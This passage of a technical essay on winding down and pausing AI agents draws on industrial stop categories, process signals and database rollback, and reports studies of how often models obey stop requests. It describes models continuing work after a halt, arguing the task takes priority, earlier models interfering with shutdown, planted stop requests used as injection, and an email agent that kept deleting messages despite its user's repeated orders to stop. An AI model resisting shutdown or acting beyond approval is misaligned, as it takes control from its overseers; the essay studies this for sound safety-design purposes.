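With ten calls of up to 100 records each, the agent could change 1,000 of the company's 1,200 customer records. Restricting it to the 100 accounts in batch 7 would limit the damage much more than cutting the number of calls from ten to five.

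The harness should also avoid starting a call that could still be running when the time is up. If the wind-down may last 60 seconds and a deletion can take 20, the harness should not start a deletion after the 40th second.

In the billing migration, the agent might be allowed to read both databases, ask the payment company about the refund, delete batch 7 from one system and write a report. It would not be allowed to start batch 8, email customers, send the refund again, or start new jobs or other agents. The harness should enforce this list itself, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt.

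Perez distinguishes soft stops, which reduce a system's permissions or access to tools, from hard stops, which revoke its identity and authorisations. A wind-down could begin with a soft stop and end with a hard one. When the stop request arrives, the harness would replace the agent's database password with one that works only for batch 7 and expires after 60 seconds. Because the new password expires by itself, the agent would lose access to the databases even if the harness crashed. At the time limit, the harness would refuse all further tool calls, and the operating system would kill any of the agent's processes still running.

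The default grace periods for ordinary programs may be too short for an agent to wind down. A model can take more than ten seconds to write a single reply, so an agent in a Docker container might not complete even one step of its wind-down. The company would have to make the container's grace period longer than the time it allows the agent for winding down.

A harness could also imitate the ramp monitor by keeping a list of unfinished items, such as batch 7 and the refund, and checking that the list gets shorter during the wind-down. If the list grew, or several calls in a row made no progress, the harness would cut the agent off early. The length of the list is a cruder measure than the speed of a motor, because an agent may need to read a lot before it can safely change anything. Cutting it off while it was still reading would leave the work half done.

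Some wind-downs don't need the agent. If the harness has recorded each step, ordinary code could delete the copies of batch 7 the same way every time. The agent is more useful when the work has stopped in a state nobody foresaw, but its actions are also harder to predict then.

### Two ways to tidy up batch 7

Unlike a braking drive, whose only target is zero speed, the agent has two possible targets for batch 7, because its list of permitted actions includes deleting either the copies or the originals.

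The better choice depends on why somebody stopped the migration. If the company only wanted to restart a server, the agent could reasonably complete the batch, although 100 customers would move without notice because it may no longer send emails. If the new system was calculating bills wrongly, deleting the originals would commit another 100 customers to it and destroy the records the company needed to move them back.

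Deleting the copies is usually safer because it returns the batch to its earlier condition, but it can lose information. If the new system has recorded a bank payment on one of the copies since they were made, deleting that copy also deletes the record of the payment.

The agent could also leave both sets alone and report the problem. That doesn't work well if the next invoices go out in an hour, but it does if they are a week away, because a person who knows the reason for the stop can decide what to do.

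A drive has no such discretion, and the company can remove much of the agent's by requiring it always to undo an unfinished batch or by attaching a reason to each stop request. A fixed rule makes the result easier to predict, although the refinery's operators also had fixed instructions.

### A robotaxi that stopped and then pulled over

A wind-down can also go wrong because the system has incorrect information about its surroundings. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. An investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

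A human-driven car had hit the woman first and thrown her into the taxi's lane. The taxi was travelling at 19.1 miles per hour just before it braked and at 18.6 when it struck her. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact.

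The pullover was meant as a safety measure, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. Developers of driverless cars use the term *minimal risk condition* for the stable stop a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that despite the name, this need not be the least risky condition.

Exponent traced the decision to pull over to two errors. First, the taxi's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It located the collision from objects tracked just before the impact, when the laser sensors it relied on detected only the woman's raised leg. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a milder response, a stop in the outermost lane. Second, although the taxi was already in that lane, the lane's edge was wrongly labelled on its map, so the software did not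 accept the spot as a place to stop.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The taxi carried out a planned controlled stop, but the plan did not suit the situation.

A cruder check ended the pullover early. The woman's body was resisting the taxi's motion, and one wheel's rotation stopped matching the others'. About 5.8 seconds after the impact, this mismatch triggered another stop. Like a ramp monitor, the check detected abnormal motion without identifying the cause, and the software had still not recognised that somebody was under the taxi. Koopman reports that without this stop the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. But the check took effect only after the taxi had been moving for four seconds, and the taxi needed another three to stop.

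Cruise's remote staff had no chance to prevent the pullover because the taxi was already moving when they connected to it, within five seconds of the impact. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed their approval before it moved again. He and Exponent disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the woman, but Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

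Staying still causes problems too. Cruise's taxis had already caused friction with the city by blocking roads and getting in the way of emergency crews. A car might sensibly stay where it is after a collision but pull over after an ordinary fault. In November 2023 Cruise recalled software that, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, might make a car try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still.

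Leaving the decision to people helps only if they understand the situation better than the machine does. Perez describes a chemical plant in Texas where high-pressure alarms sounded in 2014. The operators blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes, but the cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

An agent could make a similar mistake with batch 7. Suppose it noted that it had copied all 100 records, but the new system had rejected seven because of badly formatted addresses. If the agent relied on its notes and deleted the originals, it would destroy the only records of seven customers. Comparing the copies with the originals first would take perhaps two tool calls from its budget. If they didn't match, the agent should delete nothing and report the difference.

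## Stopping with power kept on

Operators sometimes want to stop a machine briefly and then resume from the same place, for example to change a drill bit. A category 2 stop brakes the machine but leaves the motor powered so that the machine holds its position. An operating system can similarly suspend a program, and many agent products can pause an agent while keeping what it needs to continue.

### Holding still under power

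A motor without power gives way when something pushes it. Schneider Electric's *SS2* explains that in a category 2 stop, the drive keeps measuring the shaft's position and corrects any deviation, so the motor can resist outside forces. Synapticon's *Safe stop functions* says that cutting the turning force at high speed can break tools, and that the machine loses its position reference. After a category 2 stop, the controller still has the position and can continue at once. Pilz gives tool changes as a typical use. wenglor's *Stop Category* allows category 2 only for changes of operating mode and rules it out for emergencies.

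A powered motor can move if its controller fails, perhaps while somebody's hand is next to the tool. The European Union's Machinery Regulation therefore normally requires a machine to cut the energy to its actuators once they have stopped. If the energy must stay on for operational reasons, the machine must monitor and maintain the standstill.

Drives can keep a stopped motor powered and use *safe operating stop* to check that its shaft stays within a narrow range of positions. *Safe stop 2* (SS2) brakes the motor first and then monitors the standstill. SEW-Eurodrive describes two variants: *SS2-t* starts monitoring after a fixed time, while *SS2-r* also monitors the braking. If the motor moves during standstill, both variants trigger safe torque off, and a mechanical brake then has to hold the load.

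Even a monitored machine can move a little. Suppose a fault makes a stopped part accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, the permitted range is 2 mm, and the drive takes 0.05 seconds to react once the part leaves that range. The part will have moved about 15 mm before the drive removes the turning force. Halving the reaction time would shorten that movement by about 8 mm, compared with about 3 mm for halving the permitted range.

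The monitor also needs a reliable measurement. ManualsLib's *Safety functions*, a drive manual, forbids using SS2 without a safety-rated encoder, the sensor that measures the shaft's position. With an ordinary encoder, the same fault that makes the motor move might also prevent the monitor from detecting the movement.

### Suspending a program

The SIGSTOP signal suspends a process. According to Debian's signal manual, a process cannot catch, block or ignore SIGSTOP or SIGKILL. The kernel gives the suspended process no more processor time, but the process keeps its memory, open files and locks. SIGCONT makes it continue from where it stopped. Most programs need no special code for this, according to the GNU manual, and resume without detecting the interruption.

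Suspending a program can affect other programs, however. If a payroll program is holding the lock on a shared file when somebody suspends it, every program that needs the file has to wait, possibly all night. Killing the payroll program would have released the lock. Network connections can also fail, because the suspended program doesn't answer and the computer at the other end may time out.

Leases prevent the endless waiting, but a program that is suspended and later resumed may act on a lease that has expired. Suppose a program has a 30-second lease on a customer's record, and somebody suspends it for a minute just before it writes to that record. The lease expires, and a second program takes over the record and changes it. When the first program resumes, it writes to the record and overwrites the second program's work. One remedy is to number the leases in order and have the database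 reject any write whose lease number is lower than the highest it has received.

A suspended process can't shut down gracefully either. If an operator sends it SIGTERM, the signal stays pending until the process resumes, and the grace period may run out before the process's handler starts. systemd avoids this by sending SIGCONT immediately after SIGTERM.

### What a paused agent keeps

To pause an agent, the harness saves the conversation and stops requesting replies from the model. Anthropic's engineers keep the session record outside the harness, so a new harness can resume from the last recorded event if the old one crashes.

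Some products have an explicit pause command. H Company's *Pause a session* states that the agent can later continue from exactly where it left off, although the command may take a moment to arrive. Other products leave the agent paused after an interruption. Anthropic's *Session event stream* describes an interrupt that ends the agent's current turn but keeps the conversation until somebody deletes the session. When the session goes idle, Anthropic also saves the agent's *sandbox*, the isolated computer in which it works, including its files and installed software. OpenAI similarly keeps the session and its earlier work when a developer cancels a turn.

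The working files may not last as long as the conversation. OpenAI may delete a hosted sandbox after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals. On E2B, which rents out sandboxes, a paused sandbox resumes with its files intact, but a killed one is replaced by a new sandbox without those files.

Products also differ in how precisely they save the agent's place in the task. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a pause before a sensitive tool call, when a developer can store the run's state and continue the same run later. LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, divides a task into steps called nodes and restarts the interrupted node from its beginning. If that node sends an email and then pauses for approval, it sends the email again when it resumes. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat.

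An agent's access to other systems can also survive a pause. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a service that periodically checks the credentials in use and renews expired login tokens if the developer has set this up. An agent paused on Friday may therefore still be able to change the billing databases on Monday. Deleting a credential removes it from running sessions without a restart, so the company can withdraw the agent's access and still keep its conversation.

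### Why releasing a stop must not restart the work

Under the EU Machinery Regulation, resetting an emergency stop button must not restart a machine, and somebody must normally start it deliberately after any stoppage. The person who releases the button may not be able to see a colleague still reaching into the machine, so operators must be able to check from the controls that nobody is in danger. If they can't, the machine must either be prevented from starting while somebody is in danger or give a warning first. It must not start unexpectedly when power returns after a cut. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if this creates no hazard.

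Agent products follow this rule only in part. A developer can give an Anthropic session a budget, and work that pauses at the limit resumes automatically when someone raises or removes the limit. An accountant who raised it could restart the billing migration without knowing that it had stopped halfway through a batch. Background work paused by an interrupt, however, stays paused when the budget changes.

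A question can also restart an agent. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, a new message to an idle session starts a new turn. If a manager asks the paused agent what happened to batch 7, the agent may answer and then delete the originals. A harness could prevent this by limiting the agent to read-only access until an authorised person explicitly tells it to resume.

### Checking that a paused agent is still

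Safe operating stop relies on a sensor on the motor's shaft. A paused agent has no equivalent unless somebody builds one, and a status of "idle" may apply only to its loop. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, a session can be idle while a *workflow run*, which is background work, is still open, and an interrupt does not end the run. Anthropic tells developers to wait for the run to end or to send a message asking the agent to stop it. Unlike SIGSTOP, the message works only if the agent complies.

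Status reports can mislead in other ways too. Anthropic's product reports the same reason for stopping when a turn is interrupted as when it finishes normally, so software that checks only this reason could treat a half-finished migration as complete. OpenAI reports cancellation as a separate outcome, but developers can still leave a task running by mistake, because closing the stream of progress reports does not cancel the task.

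The Machinery Regulation requires machines that work together to have stop controls that can also stop related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous.

For the billing migration, the company could build a monitor from the databases' own logs, which don't depend on the harness's account of the agent's actions. The monitor would allow a few seconds for in-flight actions to finish, much as SS2-t waits before it starts checking. After that, it would revoke the agent's password if the password was used to make any change. The backup job could continue if the company had listed it in advance as permitted.

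This monitor would have to react quickly. If it checked the logs once a minute, an agent deleting 50 records a second could delete 3,000 before the next check. The monitor would also fail to detect anything outside the logs, such as an email already waiting in a queue.

### When the world changes during the pause

A drive that holds position keeps measuring the shaft, so its information stays current, whereas a paused agent has only its conversation, which describes the world as it was when the agent last checked it.

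Suppose the company pauses the migration on Friday evening, when batch 7 is in both systems. On Saturday, an employee deletes the copies from the new system to tidy up. On Monday, somebody resumes the agent. Its conversation still records that the copying succeeded and that the next step is to delete the originals. If the agent follows this plan, which was correct on Friday, the company loses its last records of 100 customers.

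LangChain warns developers about this and recommends rereading outside information, such as prices or stock levels, after a long pause and before making changes. Cloudflare's approval step can hold a task for months or years. By then, the person who approved the task may have left the company, and the approval may no longer be valid.

After a long pause, an agent should therefore behave more like a machine restarting after a category 0 stop, which has to find its position again. The harness could report how long the pause lasted and require the agent to check whatever its next action depends on. For batch 7, the agent would have to compare the copies with the originals, even if it had already done so on Friday. Checking everything it had read would be safer but might take hours on a long task.

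The harness could also compare the current state with a record saved when the pause began. If another person had changed batch 7 during the pause, the harness would withdraw permission for the deletion and ask somebody to decide. This would protect the records even if the model did not check as instructed.

### When standing still does harm

A category 2 stop suits machines that are safe while they stand still. Pausing the billing migration, however, keeps the website closed and leaves the duplicates in batch 7 in place, and it doesn't stop the separate program that sends invoices.

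The company could give every pause a deadline. If it can tolerate a closed website for 15 minutes and the next invoices go out in 36 hours, somebody should look at the pause within 15 minutes. At the deadline, the harness should alert a person and leave the migration paused.

If nobody answers, the company needs another arrangement, such as a separate program that displays a notice on the site and accepts urgent requests. The company could also let the agent wind down briefly before the pause, removing the copies of batch 7 so that the site can safely reopen. The pause would then start later but could last much longer.

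### When "stop" means "pause"

A user who says "stop" may mean "wait while I check something" or "never touch these records again". The user's next action is often the best evidence of which they meant. In one example from Anthropic, a developer interrupts an agent and then tells it to fix a particular bug instead, so the developer wants the agent to keep its conversation and files. Someone who stops an agent because it is deleting the wrong customers' records probably wants its access revoked, even if they press a button labeled "pause".

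Sometimes the harness cannot determine whether a stop is final or only a pause. If it treats a final stop as a pause, the agent keeps passwords that still work, and a stray message might restart it. If it treats a pause as final and deletes everything, the user loses the agent's progress and may have to start again.

The harness can largely avoid both problems by keeping the conversation and files but suspending the credentials. The user can then inspect the work and restore access with a separate command. The extra command is a slight nuisance for someone who only wanted a minute to think, so a harness might leave access on for low-risk tasks, such as drafting a document.

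If the agent misbehaved because a web page had planted malicious instructions in its conversation, resuming the saved conversation would bring those instructions back. The company should instead give any remaining work to a new agent that has not read the page.

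## What agents do when told to stop

A controlled stop depends on the thing that is stopping. A drive follows a braking ramp that an engineer programmed, and a program responds to SIGTERM with code written in advance. A language model receives a stop request as text and generates a response, without a preset stopping routine. Researchers therefore have to measure how often each model stops when told to. In tests from 2025, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their work.

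### A halt in the middle of a health check

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard called the Recuse Signal, a line of text that a server can use to ask an agent to leave. Like robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid, it relies on voluntary compliance. The server can use "deny" to ask an agent not to start, or "halt" to ask a running agent to stop.

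To test the halt, Munirathinam told agents to check a server's health over SSH, a common way to run commands on a remote computer, and write a summary. The check usually took four commands, covering disk space, memory, load and the busiest programs. The halt arrived after the first or second command. In 20 trials it appeared at the end of the command's output, and in another 20 it came as a message in the conversation. An agent passed only if it ran no further commands.

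OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini passed none of the 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the halt, which was roughly the rest of the check. The placement of the halt affected only whether they mentioned it. They always did when it was in the conversation and never when it was in the output. By the time they mentioned it, they had typically finished the job and written the summary.

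Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the halt appeared in the command's output, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. All three models are old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. The difference between models under identical conditions is probably the more lasting finding.

Munirathinam concludes that agents are easier to turn away at the start than to stop midway, because they have not yet begun a task. GPT-4o-mini's results fit this well, since it obeyed the "deny" signal in all 20 trials, but Gemini's do not. Gemini turned back in only 11 of 20 trials, but stopped midway in 16.

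Munirathinam also tested a stop that didn't depend on the model's cooperation. The harness searched every tool result for the halt line and ended the loop when it found one. On a simulated task with six models, this worked in all 120 trials. When the same models had to stop by themselves, they did so in only 28 of 120. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, while the other five models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100.

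The perfect score mainly confirms that the harness code worked, because the model had no part in the decision. A weakness of the method is that anyone who can put the halt line into a file that the agent reads can stop the agent every time. Munirathinam's 60 checks for false stops did not test this, because they used only harmless output.

### Signed requests in recorded work

A larger study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), found newer models much more likely to stop when asked. It took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway, added a stop request and had a model continue from there. The recordings came from three collections: SWE-bench Verified (bugs to fix in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks to carry out by typing commands) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). The study ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 50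 tasks from each collection, six wordings of the request and ten stopping points.

Each stop request carried a digital signature, which the model could ask the harness to check. The model could then stop, postpone the stop or refuse. Postponing, refusing or trying to continue the task counted as non-compliance. The harness blocked any task commands the model issued.

Non-compliance averaged 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat, but it varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

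In some of the remaining tests, the reply contained neither a valid choice nor any task work, and Biyani and colleagues counted these replies separately. The models registered a stop in 96.8% of the SWE-bench tests, 90.3% on Terminal-Bench and 96.7% on SWE-chat. Some of the unclear replies would have been harmless in practice, since many harnesses end the loop when a reply contains no tool call.

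Biyani and colleagues had another model sort the non-compliant replies by the reason given. On SWE-bench, the agent argued that the work was nearly finished in 14.4% of these replies and that the task took priority in 12.0%, and it gave no reason in about half. On SWE-chat, it gave the task priority in 25.8%. Doubt about who had sent the request explains only part of the problem, because the harness had already confirmed the signature in 60.8% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies.

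The timing of the stop also made some difference. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last, and agents more often claimed to be nearly finished. An agent stopped during batch 12 of the billing migration might therefore be more likely to continue than one stopped during batch 2. But on Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked around the middle and was lowest at the end.

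The wording of the request also mattered. In one request, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop immediately. It treated this as a reason to hurry, responding, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

The low overall rates may understate non-compliance in real use, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to be a test, and the benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same models gave to transcripts of real use, and non-compliance in SWE-chat was still low. That is somewhat reassuring, although these estimates don't show whether the tested models themselves recognised a test.

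The other reason is that the requests arrived during ordinary work. People often stop an agent because it has gone wrong, and whatever made it go wrong may also affect how it responds to the stop. Biyani and colleagues note that they did not test agents pursuing goals of their own, which might resist more, or agents that prevent an operator from sending a request.

### Telling a genuine stop from a planted one

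If an agent obeys every stop request, anyone who can put text in front of it, for example in a web page or a customer's file, can halt its work. Biyani and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench by hiding a stop request in data the agent had to read. The request was worded as an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer. They also ran all six requests openly, with no signatures or other way to check them.

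| Model | Stopped, signature available | Stopped, no signature | Stopped, no signature, "human overseer" wording only | Stopped by planted copy (a failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 82% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 100% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 100% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 100% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 100% | 15 of 32 |
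| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 100% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 96% | 1 of 32 |

Removing the signatures made six of the seven models less likely to stop. Biyani and colleagues report larger effects than those in the table, such as a rise in Fable 5's non-compliance from 0% to 23.0%, but they counted replies without a clear choice as non-compliance only in the runs without signatures. If every test without a registered stop is counted as a failure in both conditions, Fable 5's failure rate rose from 6.1% to 23.0%. DeepSeek stopped more often without signatures, perhaps because the signature procedure gave it more ways to format a reply wrongly.

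Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents unable to verify a request's sender tend either to obey planted stops or to ignore genuine ones. That describes Gemini, which stopped for nearly everything, and Qwen, which ignored every planted request and many genuine ones, but it is too pessimistic about some of the other models. When the wording was identical, Kimi and DeepSeek obeyed the open request every time and the planted copy in only 5 of 32 runs. Fable 5 obeyed even fewer of the planted copies. These models could often tell the two apart by where the text appeared, although 32 planted requests per model is a small sample.

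Developers are also training models to ignore planted instructions of every kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this newer model withstood 99.79% of such attacks in internal tests, up from 96.23%. The share that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. Such training should make planted stops less effective, but it could also make a model less likely to obey a genuine stop that arrives inside a tool result, as those from Munirathinam's servers do.

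It is safer for the harness to check the signature before the model receives the request. Ordinary code can do this reliably, and the model then doesn't have to judge whether a message that interrupts its work is authentic. If the signature is valid, the harness can also enforce the stop. OpenAI's safeguards for its own use of Astra also keep a stop outside the model, using a monitoring system that alerts people who can halt the work.

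### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent she was using to tidy her email. It ran on a Mac mini in her home and took instructions from her phone. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

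Her real inbox was much larger, and its size triggered *compaction*, in which a harness shortens a long conversation so that the model can still read it. According to Yue, whose explanation Willison (2026) reproduces with a screenshot, compaction removed her original instruction. The agent began deleting emails. She told it not to at 6:01 p.m., then wrote "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. It kept issuing commands until she ran to the computer and killed every process on it. By then the agent had deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

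Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. It replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* adds that the agent promised not to do so again. The reply is only weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just restated the instruction and the model could have agreed without any record of the original.

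The screenshot does not show why the messages failed. The harness may have held them until the agent finished its current round of work, in which case the model would not have seen them in time to stop. Or the model may have received them and carried on, as GPT-4o did in the health check. Better training could fix only the second problem, while the first requires a change to the harness.

Soon afterwards, OpenClaw (2026) released a version with a longer list of phrases that the software itself treats as a command to stop. The additions included "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed. The phrase must be the whole message, which prevents false alarms when a user writes something like "stop the newsletters" and wants the agent to do more work. But a frightened user who types "stop deleting my emails" would still be relying on the model to recognise the command.

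A later release, OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), lets users correct an agent on some connections while it is still responding. It also resumes some interrupted tasks after a restart. This is convenient after a power cut, but anyone who stops an agent as Yue did should check that the deletion doesn't resume when the computer comes back on.

Yue had the right to stop the agent and knew she needed to, but she had no working way to do it from her phone. This may be common. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where somebody could have stopped an agent but nobody did, the missing element was mostly technical capacity, while for harms such as misinformation it was mostly legal authority.

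### When tidying up counts as disobedience

Under the Recuse standard, an agent that receives a halt must cease its current operation and must not treat the unfinished task as a reason to continue. It should also stop gracefully, completing "only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state", and then report what it did. Munirathinam's test, however, counts any further command as a failure to stop, even one issued to reach a safe state.

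That is fair for the health check, whose commands only read information. The server is equally safe wherever the agent stops, so the minimal step is to do nothing. Munirathinam acknowledges that the measure cannot distinguish an agent wrapping up from one ignoring the halt, but argues that finishing the check breaks the standard either way.

The same scoring is harder to defend for tasks that change things, as many in ShutdownMod do. A request for a short delay counts as non-compliance, and so does any task command. On Terminal-Bench, even an empty command that only makes the terminal wait can count. On SWE-bench, the stop request replaced the output of the agent's last command, so the agent did not learn whether that command had worked. An agent that tried to check before stopping, as a careful engineer would want to, would fail the test.

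Biyani and colleagues can reasonably defend their scoring. Most of their requests told the agent to cease all activity and terminate immediately, so an agent that tidied up first was disobeying. An operator also needs to know that an agent will give up control at once, because some stops leave no time for anything else. The problem is treating the score as a measure of how well an agent stops. The scoring would work as follows for batch 7 of the billing migration, which is in both systems when the stop arrives.

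| What the agent does | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | Compliant | 100 customers remain in both systems |
| Deletes the copies, reports and stops | Non-compliant | Each customer is in one system |
| Asks for 30 seconds to delete the copies | Non-compliant | Depends on the answer |
| Deletes the originals and starts batch 8 | Non-compliant | The migration continues against orders |

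This measure gives the most useful response and the most dangerous one the same score. Training a model to do well on it would teach the model to stop immediately in every case, even when the operator had given it a minute to clean up.

It is hard to know how many of the non-compliant replies were attempts at a wind-down, because the list of reasons had no category for leaving things in a safe state. The closest category, "nearly finished", is ambiguous. In one test, Kimi confirmed that a stop request was genuine and then postponed stopping because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. Submitting the fix might save useful work, but it would also finish the task that somebody had just told it to stop.

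Some non-compliant replies reflected confusion over the procedure more than resistance. On SWE-chat, 18.5% of the non-compliant replies with a usable label accepted the stop in words but chose the option to postpone it, without asking for time or mentioning unfinished work. For the plainest request, which told the agent to stop now, the share was 46.2%. Nearly all the failures on that request came from Qwen, so Qwen's non-compliance rate of 18.2%, the highest of any model on SWE-chat, may overstate how much it resisted stopping.

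### What a test of wind-down would have to measure

Neither study shows whether a model given a limited wind-down would use it to reach a safe state or to get more of the task done. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 rarely tried to continue after a signed request, even with work unfinished, which suggests that they might also accept a narrow list of final actions. But Kimi hurried when it read that its budget was running out, and a wind-down budget, which would also be small, might have the same effect.

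A test could distinguish winding down from trying to finish by varying how many more tool calls the agent is allowed. Suppose researchers stopped a simulated migration during batch 7 and gave the agent 3, 10 or 30 more calls. Comparing the records, deleting the copies and checking the result might take three. An agent that was winding down would stop after about three calls whatever its allowance, while one that was trying to finish the migration would get further with a larger allowance. The commands in ShutdownMod did not run, but in this test they would have to run on disposable copies of the databases so that researchers could examine the records afterwards.

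The test should also include stops that need no tidying, such as one just after a batch is complete. An agent that kept working after such a stop would be using the wind-down as an excuse to continue. The reason for the stop should vary too, because it determines whether the agent should finish batch 7 or undo it.

The harness's messages to the agent would affect the results of a wind-down test. Joshi found that when a stop closed an open request for permission, the harness sent the model a message saying that the user had denied the action and that the model should not retry it, although nobody had refused it. An agent that read this in the middle of batch 7 could conclude that the user objected to deleting the copies, and leave both sets in place. Joshi recommends separate messages for an action that nobody refused, one that did not run and one that did not finish. Without these distinctions,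 the test would partly measure the harness.

Researchers could run the test with and without a harness that blocks any action outside the permitted list. The harness would prevent the agent from starting batch 8, but the agent could still delete the wrong records. Researchers should also run ordinary clean-up code from the same starting points. If the code left the databases in as good a state as the agent did, the company would have little reason to let the agent act after a stop.

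## Undoing unfinished work as a database does

A database uses ordinary code to clean up after a stop, the same way every time. When it aborts a transaction, none of the transaction's changes remain, and no other transaction has relied on them. Database engineers call the all-or-nothing rule *atomicity* and the separation between simultaneous transactions *isolation*. If an agent's work had both properties, nobody would have to figure out what the agent had left half done.

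### One abort, step by step

Suppose a bank moves $200 from Ana's account, which holds $500, to Ben's, which holds $300. The database keeps a *log*, a file to which it adds the old and new values for every change. A stop arrives after both balances have changed but before the transaction *commits*, which would make its changes permanent.

| Record | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| 1 | Transfer begins |
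| 2 | Ana: old balance $500, new balance $300 |
| 3 | Ben: old balance $300, new balance $500 |
| 4 | Undo of record 3: Ben back to $300; next record to undo is 2 |
| 5 | Undo of record 2: Ana back to $500; nothing left to undo |
| 6 | Transfer over |

The database adds records 4 to 6 during the abort. It undoes changes in reverse order because a transaction may change the same row more than once. If Ana's balance had gone from $500 to $300 and then to $250, restoring the old values in forward order would leave her with $300 instead of $500. The database needs no rules specific to bank transfers, because the old values in the log are enough.

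### Recovering after a crash

A database keeps recently used data in memory and copies it to disk when convenient. After a power cut, the disk may therefore contain changes from unfinished transactions and lack changes from finished ones. *Write-ahead logging* lets the database repair both problems. The log record of a change must reach the disk before the changed data does, and a transaction counts as committed only once its commit record is on the disk.

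Researchers at IBM published ARIES, the best-known recovery method based on such a log, in 1992. It starts with an analysis pass, which reads the recent part of the log to find out which transactions were unfinished and which data on the disk may be out of date. A redo pass then reapplies every logged change that the disk lacks, even those of unfinished transactions. This restores the database to its exact state at the crash, so the last pass has a known starting point. That pass, called undo, works backwards through the log and reverses the unfinished transactions.

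Records 4 and 5 matter if the database crashes during an abort. Suppose the power fails just after the database writes record 4. On restart, the undo pass finds that record, which points to record 2, and goes straight to restoring Ana's balance. Without record 4, it would reverse Ben's change again. Restoring an old balance twice does no harm, but some systems log an operation such as "add $200" instead of the balances, and reversing that twice would take $400 from Ben.

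A harness that undoes an agent's work needs the same protection. If it crashes after removing 60 of the 100 copies in batch 7, a log of its own undo steps lets it continue from the 61st. The log would also prevent the harness from repeating a step such as reversing a credit to a customer's account.

### Aborting without an undo pass

When a transaction changes a row in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, PostgreSQL writes a new version of the row and keeps the old one. Each version includes the number of the transaction that created it, and other transactions ignore the version unless that transaction has committed. To abort, PostgreSQL only has to mark the transaction as aborted. The versions it created stay on the disk until a cleaning process removes them.

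An abort therefore takes about as long for ten million rows as for ten. After a crash, PostgreSQL replays its log but needs no undo pass. But this design uses more disk space, especially while a long transaction is open, because PostgreSQL has to keep old row versions that the transaction might still need.

A coding agent that works on its own branch of a project, separate from the version everyone else uses, has much the same advantage. If somebody stops the agent, the team doesn't merge the branch.

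### Savepoints, slow rollbacks and cascading aborts

A transaction can set a *savepoint* and later undo only what came after it. If a booking transaction reserves a flight, sets a savepoint and then fails to reserve a hotel, it can return to the savepoint and try another hotel without losing the flight. The flight reservation is still provisional, and aborting the whole transaction would undo it too.

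In databases that undo changes row by row, a rollback can take as long as the original work, and sometimes longer. An administrator who aborts a three-hour update near its end may have to wait another three hours, while other users wait for the locked rows. Killing the database doesn't help, because the rollback resumes when the database restarts. A rollback is therefore a long overrun, but the database spends it returning to its starting state.

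Isolation keeps a transaction from relying on changes that might be undone. Suppose that before the bank transfer aborts, a second transaction reads Ben's new balance of $500 and pays a $400 bill from it. Once the transfer aborts, Ben has only $300, so the database must also abort the bill payment and anything that relied on it, which is called a *cascading abort*. If the payment has already committed, the database can't fix the records by aborting it. Most databases avoid these problems by hiding uncommitted changes from other transactions, using locks or old row versions.

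### Three ways to shut down PostgreSQL

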